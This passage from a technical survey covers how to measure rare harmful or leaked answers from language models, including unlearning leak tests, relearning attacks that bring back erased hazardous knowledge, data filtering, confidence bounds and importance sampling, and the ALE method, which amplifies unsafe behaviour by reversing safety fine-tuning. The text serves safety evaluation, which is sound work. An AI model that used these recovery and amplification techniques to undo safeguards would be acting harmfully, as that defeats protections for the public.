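- The answer has a probability of exactly zero. A tester can check this by reading the logits and the code that draws the tokens.
- The answer will not appear in the expected use. A tester has to estimate how often it appears and compare that rate with the number of replies the service will give.
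- The weights no longer contain the knowledge behind the answer. A tester can train the model further and see whether the answer returns faster than a model that never had the knowledge would learn it.

None of these claims implies the others. A program can block an answer that the weights still contain, and a model that lacks the knowledge can still guess it.

### When a probability is exactly zero

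Softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the logits are finite, so under that condition no prompt or fine-tuning can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero. Zeros come from the program that runs the model, through truncation, masking or underflow.

Masking sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Developers use masks to force a reply into a fixed format, such as a bare "Yes" or "No", which rules out every other reply. Masking a single word is much less effective, because the model can still spell the word from smaller tokens or use a synonym.

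Underflow happens when a number is too small for the computer's number format and rounds to zero. Programs usually subtract the highest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so the top token gets a weight of 1 and a token d nats below it gets exp(−d). The formats differ greatly in how small a weight they can store:

| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap at which a weight becomes zero |
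|---|---|---|
| float16 (16 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 17 nats |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | about 93 nats |
| float32 (32 bits) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 104 nats |

Some systems also treat the very smallest of these numbers as zero, which lowers the limits to about 10, 87 and 87 nats.

In the refusal example, "Yes" is 25 nats below "Sorry" at a temperature of 0.2. Its probability is one in 72 billion, which rounds to zero in float16 but stays positive in the other two formats. At a temperature of 0.05, the gap is 100 nats, and "Yes" has a positive weight only in float32.

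Random sampling can also exclude a token whose probability is above zero. A 32-bit random number between 0 and 1 typically takes one of about 17 million values, so a program that picks tokens by comparing this number with running totals of their probabilities may never pick a token with a probability of one in 72 billion.

A zero from underflow depends on the settings, and a new prompt or a higher temperature can undo it. Log-probabilities are therefore a better test than probabilities. The log-probability of "Yes" at a temperature of 0.2 is −25, which every format can store. Only a value of minus infinity points to a mask or truncation, and these belong to the system built around the model, not to its weights.

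### Tokens that can never be the most probable

Some tokens have a positive probability in every context but can never come first. "The" in the refusal example is one of them. Its vector is a weighted average of the vectors for "Sure" and "Yes":

(1, 0) = ⅔ × (1, 1) + ⅓ × (1, −2)

Since a logit is an inner product with the context vector, the logit of "The" is always the same weighted average of the other two logits. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so no prompt can make "The" more likely than both "Sure" and "Yes". Its probability stays below 35% for every context vector. Greedy decoding would never select it, except perhaps in a tie, but sampling at a temperature of 1 selects it 4.2% of the time.

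A model can be unable to rank a particular token first in any context because the context vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, a limit called a low-rank softmax. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked how often this happens in real models. For each token, they searched for a context vector that would rank it first, starting from the token's own vector. If this quick search failed, they used a slower method that either found such a vector or proved that none exists.

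"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" checked models for tokens that no context vector can make the most probable. It found none in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, where a quick search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average to find a context vector that put the token first. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, mostly stray characters and rare fragments of words. All 13 came from one family with context vectors of 512 numbers.

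The limit probably matters even less in current language models. When Grivas and colleagues filled the vectors for 10,000 tokens with random numbers, they expected no affected tokens once each vector had more than about 30 numbers. The largest K2-Horizon model has 6,144 numbers per vector. Trained vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. Even if a suitable context vector exists, there may be no prompt that produces it.

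### Rare enough for the expected use

In the ideal results worked out earlier, a prompt or fine-tuning multiplies each base probability by a positive factor, so it only reweights what the model could already write. Some people therefore doubt that either can remove an answer. But many modest factors can multiply to almost nothing. Ten independent cues of two nats each divide the odds of an answer by 485 million. If the answer started at 1%, it would now appear about once in 48 billion replies, or once in 130 years at a million replies a day. It seems fair to call the answer absent for that service under that prompt.

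This argument's weak point is its assumption that the factors are independent. Cues overlap, and the tokens in a reply also depend on one another. Lowering the probability of every token moderately can make an answer much rarer than lowering only the first token's probability sharply. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. If training lowers every probability to 0.5, the answer's probability falls to about one in a million. If training lowers the first token's probability to one in 1,000 and leaves the others alone, the answer still appears about once in 7,400 replies.

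To judge whether an answer is rare enough, one needs the chance that it appears at least once in n replies. If each reply contains it with probability p, independently of the others, that chance follows the same formula as pass@K:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per reply | 100 replies | 10,000 replies | 1 million replies | 1 billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
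| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

When an answer's probability per request, p, is small, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests depends almost entirely on the expected number of appearances, n × p. If that number is one, the chance is 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over a year, a service with a million relevant requests a day would need p to be below about one in 36 billion.

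An average rate can hide large differences between requests. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in 1% of its replies to each request, while another always gives one for 1% of requests and never for the rest. Both average 1%, but someone who picks a request at random and tries it 128 times has a 72% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first model and a 1% chance from the second. A tester should therefore report rates for individual requests as well as the average.

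### What greedy tests of unlearning miss

Unlearning offers good evidence on this question because researchers know exactly which answers the model should no longer give. For a long time they tested mainly with greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compared such tests with sampling in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*.

One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword that answers the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have lost the knowledge, but some sampled replies were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The true rates may be much lower than these bounds.

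Scholten and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the answers and then try to make it forget some of the authors. For one question, the team sampled 1,024 replies from models unlearned in different ways and scored how many words each reply shared with the true answer. Some pairs of models had the same greedy score but very different spreads of sampled scores. For two simple methods, the average sampled score on the benchmark matched the greedy score, but greedy decoding missed the occasional reply that revealed much more of the true answer.

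The same thing happened with a harmful request from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours. In all three models tested, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled replies was higher than that of the greedy reply. The paper shows these toxicity distributions for single requests, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

### Leakage over repeated samples

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how the risk grows when someone asks the same question repeatedly. They score each reply from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full leak) and define

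leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

which is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If a reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance of at least one leak. They sampled n = 200 replies per question and, with c of them leaking, estimated that chance as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The estimate averages over every possible batch of k replies from the 200, so it varies less than an estimate from a single batch. When k is large, a single leak raises the estimate a lot. If one of the 200 replies leaks, the estimate at k = 128 is 0.64, because a random batch of 128 has a 128/200 chance of including that reply.

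On TOFU, they used a model with one billion parameters and sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Another model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer:

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
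| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is related to DPO but only lowers the probability of answers. BLUR-NPO is a later variant. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty, which makes replies to the forbidden questions less varied. In this test, the penalty leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

Leak@k can't fall as k grows, because adding replies never lowers the maximum, so the rise within each row isn't by itself evidence against unlearning. The useful comparison is with the last row, which is for a retrained model that never saw the answers. At 128 replies, NPO's score was only about halfway between the original model's and the retrained model's.

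Leakage depended heavily on the sampling settings. It hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but without truncation it grew even at a temperature of 0.2. Top-p at 0.2 keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so sampling becomes close to greedy decoding.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a likely reason for the leaks. In one example, greedy decoding doesn't pick the first token of a number the model was trained to forget, but if sampling draws that token, the model completes the number with high confidence. This resembles the case above in which training lowers only the first token's probability.

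Leakage also rose on two other benchmarks as more replies were sampled. On MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC articles, NPO's score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.23 for one reply to 0.94 for the best of 128. The multiple-choice results on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons, are harder to interpret because a model that guessed at random among four options would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

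A better WMDP test removed the multiple-choice options and had a language model judge the written answers. Leakage again rose for RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on forbidden topics. NPO showed no leakage, but only because the model wrote gibberish. A zero leakage rate is not very informative if the model can no longer answer any question in that domain.

### When a leaked answer is a guess

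One MUSE-News question is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. All three unlearned models that Reisizadeh and colleagues show for this question gave 669 in their most revealing reply out of 64, and so did the model retrained without the article. The retrained model can't have learned the number from the article, but 669 is a natural guess when the question contains 666.

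The retrained model's score of 0.622 on TOFU suggests that lucky guesses are common or that the judge was lenient. In either case, an unlearned model's leak rate is hard to interpret without the rate of a model that never had the knowledge. Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive, but a tester can write questions about invented facts of the same kind and measure how often the model's answers are scored as leaks.

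RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, is the clearest counterexample to the view that sampling always brings answers back. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then repeatedly samples replies to the forbidden questions, adds those that leak the answer to the data the model should forget, and trains again. This targets the whole distribution, including different wordings of the same answer. The model scored 0.397 on the authors it was supposed to remember, slightly above the original model's 0.369, so the method did not work by damaging the model in general.

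The remaining leaks were concentrated in a few questions. A question that leaked at least once in 200 replies has a leak@128 between 0.64 and 1, so an average of 0.041 means that about 4% to 6% of the questions leaked at least once.

The other questions had no leaks, but each was sampled too few times to rule out a low leak rate. At 95% confidence, 128 clean replies to a question rule out only rates above about 2.3%, and 200 rule out only rates above 1.5%. If the true rate were 1% and a thousand people asked that question, at least one would almost certainly see the answer. Across all the questions, the average rate is around 0.1%, but that doesn't show that any particular question is safe.

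RULE also trains on the questions used in the test and can select leaks with the same score the test uses, so the result may not carry over to reworded questions. The result was much weaker on MUSE-News, where the score rose from 0.15 for one reply to 0.68 for 128 replies, and the model lost more than a third of its score on the news it was meant to keep.

A score far below the retrained model's is also suspicious, because a model with no knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors would sometimes guess correctly. A model that almost never does must have learned which answers to avoid, which is itself information about the correct ones. RULE's TOFU result is good evidence that training can make answers rare in the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the weights have lost the knowledge.

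### Relearning tests

A model that rarely gives an answer may still have the knowledge in its weights but be unlikely to produce the opening words that lead to it. Sampling alone therefore can't show whether the knowledge was removed. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model a little more and check whether the forgotten answers return.

If the data for this training contains the forgotten facts, any model would learn them, so only how fast it learns them is informative. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test, which leaves the target facts out of the new training data and uses a retrained model that never saw them as a control. Unlearned models tend to recover the facts, while the control should not.

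*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains a model to forget everything except a chosen domain. After further fine-tuning on only 400 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the method suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them. That seems right, because 400 ordinary instructions could hardly have taught the model those abilities.

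Other tests train on the forgotten data itself:

- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained Llama 2 models on the TOFU answers they had unlearned. After unlearning with NPO and two other common methods, the answers returned rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed this down, but not to the pace of a model retrained without the data.
- *BLADE* (2026) fine-tuned its models for a single pass through the forgotten data. Its own method had the best overall score of eight on one TOFU test with a language model as judge, yet both it and PDU, the runner-up, lost ground in the relearning test.

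Erased knowledge may return because unlearning changes the weights very little. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks in which researchers can trace each piece of knowledge to particular weights. Erasing one piece often left the weights close to their earlier values. Later training on unrelated pieces moved the weights back along almost exactly the same line, and the erased knowledge became recognisable again.

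In a related account, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most unlearning methods change the directions in which a model's internal activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Its method instead changes directions in which activations vary less, and models treated this way recovered less of the forgotten knowledge when trained further on three data sets. If this holds up, fragility is partly a fault of current methods and not an unavoidable property of unlearning.

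Training on related text can bring back facts that the text doesn't contain. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that this happens because the training affects the part of the model that holds the hidden knowledge more strongly than the part that covers it up. This theory applies to knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, as in TOFU, but not to knowledge from pretraining, where most dangerous knowledge would come from.

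### Models that never saw the data

If knowledge is hard to erase from a model, developers can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

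The test of the models' knowledge used questions from WMDP but excluded those that other models could answer from the options alone. This was necessary because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than the unfiltered one, with no visible loss of other abilities. They still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful topics.

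The advantage looks smaller in two later papers, at least by a different measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) treated medicine as the forbidden subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text each model needed to bring its prediction loss down to that of an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU. A model trained with individual medical tokens removed, including those in otherwise harmless documents, needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

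Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a similar set-up and added a way of actively suppressing medicine. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps on filtered text, they took one reversed step on some of the removed medical documents. The table gives the medical tokens, in millions, needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
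| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining was much harder to undo than RMU applied afterwards, and its advantage grew with model size. The sizes aren't perfectly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering for the largest model. Even the best figure, about two million tokens, is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

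Fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, undid document filtering here, while 300 million tokens did not in *Deep Ignorance*. The different measures probably explain much of the difference. Both later papers used models pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on PubMed, a collection of medical research. A model can get better at predicting PubMed text by learning its style and common phrases, without learning the facts that an exam question requires. The unfiltered model's loss is also easy to match because that model had no special training on PubMed. The *Deep Ignorance* test is closer to what people mean by knowledge, although it covers only one subject and models that are small by current standards.

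Filtering is also limited in practice because enormous data sets are hard to label accurately, and any harmful document the filter misses stays in the training data (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information by mixing rewritten, incorrect biology documents into the last stage of pretraining, but this often raised the models' scores on the forbidden questions.

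A model that lacks the knowledge can still give the answer if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A developer whose product can search the web therefore has to test the model with search switched on.

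## Estimating how often a rare harmful answer appears

To show that a harmful answer is rare enough for a service, a developer must estimate how often it appears. The simplest method is to sample replies and count the harmful ones, but this takes many samples when the answer is rare. Newer methods sample from a modified model in which the answer is common, then use those samples to estimate the original model's rate. They can require far fewer samples, but they can also miss failures that the original model produces and the modified one rarely does.

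### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester samples n independent replies from a model (researchers call them rollouts) and none is harmful. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, sets the upper bound at the rate that would give so good a result only 5% of the time. With no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is

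U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works for more than about 30 cases.

| Replies tested, none harmful | Upper bound on the rate | Failures still possible in 100 million queries |
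|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

One failure in 2,000 replies would raise the upper bound to 0.24%. Some testers instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that its upper end falls below the true rate. When n replies contain no failures, this raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n.

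*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero until a failure appears. A test with no failures therefore can't distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one. Measuring the rate takes more replies than bounding it. With k failures, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, so reducing it to 20% requires 25 failures. If one reply in 100,000 fails, it takes about 2.5 million replies to see that many.

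Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has a certain failure rate or only half that rate, and 520 prompts produce no failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 replies without a failure can't double the odds of the lower rate.

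### What a test report should state

The bound assumes that the replies are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others. A tester who picks 20 prompts at random and samples 100 replies to each has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. The formula would then give a bound of 0.15%, although the true failure rate is 2%.

The tester also has to fix the number of replies in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alarms in detecting AI-written text, warns that anyone who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different method. Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 0.15%, a test of 2,000 replies has only a 5% chance of finding no harmful answers, but if the test is run ten times, there is a 40% chance that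 at least one run finds none.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that labels replies as harmful or harmless, can matter even more. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies, the bound on the true rate doubles. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the tester can't measure a rate of one in 100,000 without checking the flagged replies another way.

Kaur stresses that a measured failure rate belongs to the whole test procedure and not to the model alone. A test report should therefore state:

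- the prompts, including any system prompt, and how the tester chose them
- the model version, temperature, truncation and maximum reply length
- how many prompts there were and how many replies the tester sampled for each
- who or what judged the replies, and how often the judge errs in each direction
- the number of failures and the upper bound, with its confidence level

Not every published result gives such a bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded an answer in 2,800 rollouts, which bounds the rate at 0.11%. It also cites a share of 0.0% in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. A figure like that gives a bound only if the number of samples is known. The rate could still be 0.3% after 1,000 clean replies, or 0.003% after 100,000.

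### Importance sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Such a test takes more than three million replies per model, so the researchers looked for a way to estimate the rates with less computation.

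Importance sampling draws replies from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If P is the original distribution and Q the proposal, the estimated rate from n replies is

(1/n) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. On average, each harmful reply y makes up a fraction Q(y) of the samples and is weighted by P(y)/Q(y). Q cancels, so the reply contributes P(y) on average, and adding up these contributions gives the original rate of harmful replies.

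Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A in 0.008% of replies and harmful answer B in 0.002%, a total of one in 10,000. This is what one would expect from 1,000 replies of a proposal that gives these answers half of the time:

| Reply | Original model | Proposal | Weight | Expected number | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.08 |
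| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 30% | 0.000067 | 300 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 500 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.10, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. The relative standard error is about 5%. Plain sampling would need 4.3 million replies for the same precision, and a plain sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer.

The savings are much smaller in practice, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways with very different weights. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get matching estimates, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

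### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The estimate is right on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the original model can. Even then, the estimate can be unreliable in practice, because the proposal may produce some of those replies too rarely.

Suppose the original model also gives a third harmful answer, C, in 0.09% of replies, which raises the total rate to 0.1%. The proposal gives C only once in 100,000 replies, so each C has a weight of 90. In 99% of tests with 1,000 replies, C never appears and the estimate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. In nearly all the other tests, C appears once and the estimate is about 9%, 90 times the true rate.

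*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to detect from the test results. In the example, half of the sampled replies are harmful and the weights of A and B look normal, so the tester has no sign that C exists.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful replies sooner. But 10,000 replies are too few to confirm a rate of one in eight million, and under-coverage could make the original wording look safer than it is.

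One alternative is to sample only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift their sampling budget towards unfinished replies that look likely to become harmful, based on the model's internal representations. This method needs no proposal, but it could still neglect a harmful reply that begins harmlessly. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from statistical physics. According to Angell and colleagues, Dorman and Gillman's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so the work provides little evidence yet about safety failures.

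### How ALE works

ALE, short for "amplify, locate, estimate", uses the change that safety fine-tuning made to the model's log-probabilities, so the tester needs the model from before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made a failure rarer, reversing and exaggerating that change should make the failure more common.

Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a short Python function that compares two secret strings, such as a stored key and the one a user sent. An ordinary equality test can stop at the first difference, so the time it takes can reveal how much of a guess is right. Python also has a comparison function that avoids this leak, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use it. A reply counts as a failure if it contains an ordinary equality test, which a program can detect by parsing the code.

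A sample of 2,000 rollouts from either the base or the fine-tuned model typically contains no failures. Measuring both models' failure rates by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

The first step, amplification, is logit-diff amplification in reverse. A strength of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and positive strengths continue past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. In the example, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with strength over part of this range, then flattens because the rate can't exceed 100%.

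The second step locates the best place to measure. A high strength produces plenty of failures, but measuring on the flat part would give the wrong slope. ALE finds a point before the bend without labelling any replies, by computing the KL divergence of the amplified model from the base model. As a rough approximation, it divides replies only into failures and non-failures and ignores every other change. If the base model fails at rate q and the amplified one at rate P, the divergence is then

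D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Once every reply fails, D levels off at −log q. The program can calculate q from this plateau and then solve the equation for P at other strengths. For example, a plateau at 8.86 nats would mean a base rate q of about one in 7,000, and a divergence D of 0.70 nats would then mean a failure rate P of 12%.

ALE uses these values of P only to find the straight part of the curve. The plateau alone would give the base rate if the approximation were exact, but amplification also changes which failures and which harmless replies the model writes. To find the straight part, ALE looks for three neighbouring intervals with nearly the same slope, and it measures at the upper end of the last such stretch. In the string-comparison example, it used 128 unlabelled rollouts at each strength and selected the stretch from 3.0 to 4.5.

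The third step estimates the failure rate, which was 12.1% at a strength of 4.5 (124 of 1,024 rollouts). To extrapolate back from this single point, ALE also needs the slope, which it gets from the probabilities of the sampled failures.

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so its relative growth is the average of theirs, weighted by probability. For example, if there are only two failing replies, one with a probability of 6% that grows by 1 nat per unit of strength and one with a probability of 2% that grows by 2 nats, the failure rate grows by (6 × 1 + 2 × 2)/8 = 1.25 nats per unit.

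Reichherzer and colleagues call the growth rate of a single reply its score. For each token, the program takes the log-probability under the base model minus that under the fine-tuned model, then subtracts the average of this difference over all possible tokens at that position. The sum over the reply's tokens is its score. Since likelier failures appear more often in the sample, the plain average of their scores estimates the slope s. The rate at any lower strength b is then

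P(b) = P(4.5) × exp[(b − 4.5) × s]

With an invented slope of 1.5, the base model would fail once in about 7,000 replies and the fine-tuned model once in about 32,000. An error in the slope affects the estimate more the further we extrapolate. If the estimated slope were 10% too steep, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be too low by a factor of 2.3.

The same 1,024 rollouts can also serve as an importance sample, with the amplified model as the proposal distribution. ALE reports this second estimate as a cross-check.

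### How accurate ALE was

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 targets, each a model and task for which plain sampling had found at least five failures. Twenty-nine targets involved short pieces of code like the string comparison, and 12 involved complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41. With about 1,000 labelled rollouts, ALE could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000.

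The table compares its extrapolation with two kinds of importance sampling. "Reweighting" uses ALE's own rollouts, while "chosen proposal" spends extra labelled rollouts on finding the best strength for importance sampling:

| Method | Median error, short code | Median error, functions | Spread, functions | Labelled rollouts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36× | 1.39× | 2.36× | 21,500 |
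| ALE, reweighting | 1.35× | 1.30× | 6.25× | 21,500 |
| Chosen proposal | 1.19× | 1.42× | 4.10× | 76,800 |

The spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to count typically varies. Typical errors were similar, but extrapolation had fewer very large errors on complete functions.

ALE reduces the number of labels needed more than the number of replies sampled. Including its unlabelled rollouts, it sampled about 69,000 replies in these tests, compared with 77,000 for the chosen proposal. The benefit of needing fewer labels is modest when a parser can label code with very little compute, but it would be greater if the judge were a person or an expensive model.

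ALE has a much clearer advantage over plain sampling. In a set of 49 short-code targets that included some of the rarest, 1,024 direct rollouts produced no failures for 30. With 256 labelled rollouts at the amplified strength, ALE's estimates were within a factor of three for 39 of the 49.

### Where ALE fails

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly from the measured point to the target. A linear change in the log-odds of two tokens doesn't guarantee this for whole replies. The extrapolation also requires that fine-tuning changed the failure's probability.

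A bend is likely when there are several kinds of failure. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes one insecure program once in a million replies and another once in 100,000. When the strength is raised by 5.5 units, the first program's log-probability grows by 2 nats per unit, which brings its probability to 6%. The second's grows by only 0.1 nats per unit, so its probability stays below one in 50,000. A thousand rollouts at the higher strength will almost certainly contain only the first kind. ALE would then estimate a rate of about one in a million, which is one-eleventh of the true rate, and reweighting the same rollouts would give much the same answer.

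Reichherzer and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring how many of the target's failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures. In one case none did. Both importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while the extrapolation was 1.3 times too high. In another case 12% appeared, and even the extrapolation was eight times too low. A tester can't calculate this share, because doing so requires the direct sample that ALE is meant to replace.

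One of these tasks also shows how much the judge matters. The model had to load a settings file safely, and direct sampling found 13 failures across two fine-tuned versions. All 13 programs used the safe loading function and failed only because they didn't catch an error, so they don't demonstrate the security flaw the test was meant to detect. The extrapolation matched the first version's count within 14%, but this may be partly luck, because none of the failing programs that direct sampling found for that version appeared among its amplified failures.

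The estimate also depends heavily on where ALE measures. When the researchers moved the measurement one unit further from the fine-tuned model, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. ALE therefore gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled rollouts fail. The researchers added this rule after drawing the direct sample for a task on which ALE's estimate would have been up to 71 times too high, and they left that task out of the 41. A test on new tasks with the rule fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

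These results all come from one eight-billion-parameter model, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code. They are good evidence that extrapolation can work over several orders of magnitude when failures are simple. Harmful answers in ordinary prose can take many more forms, so the method's weaknesses could affect estimates for them more often.

### Logit-path extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri had proposed a simpler version of this idea in 2026. Their method mixes the model's logits with those of a less safe variant and measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate followed a roughly straight line wherever the rate was below 50%, so they fitted a line to several mixtures and extended it to the original model.

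The test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests with which the model had never complied in 100 rollouts. The task was to distinguish requests that got at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those that got none. Logit-path extrapolation matched plain sampling on this task while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. But this comparison measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method could rank them perfectly while overestimating every rate tenfold.

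Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two ways of finding the slope. With the same number of labelled rollouts, the median error on 32 targets was 2.11× for a line through four points and 1.35× for ALE. They applied the line to ALE's amplification path, so the comparison doesn't test Pernice and Aranguri's less safe variant. ALE also used unlabelled rollouts to choose the measuring point.

Importance sampling did worse than extrapolation for Pernice and Aranguri but did best on short code for Reichherzer and colleagues. The choice of proposal probably explains much of the difference. Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant, while the best method on short code used a carefully chosen strength. Importance sampling can easily miss relevant replies if the proposal is too far from the original model.

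### Rare replies and rare prompts

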